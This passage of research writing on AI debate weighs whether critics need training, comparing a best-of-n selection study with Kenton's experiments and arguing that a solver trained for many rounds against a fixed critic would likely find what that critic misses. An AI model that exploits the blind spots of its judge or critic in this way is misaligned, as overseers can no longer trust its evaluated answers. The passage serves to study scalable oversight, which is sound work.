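It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection instead of training, picking the answers that did best with a weaker judge. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing. In Kenton's early experiments, however, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results no better than the baseline. The two findings may be compatible, because selecting among a few of the solver's usual answers is unlikely to reveal what a fixed critic misses, whereas training the solver against that critic for thousands of rounds probably would.
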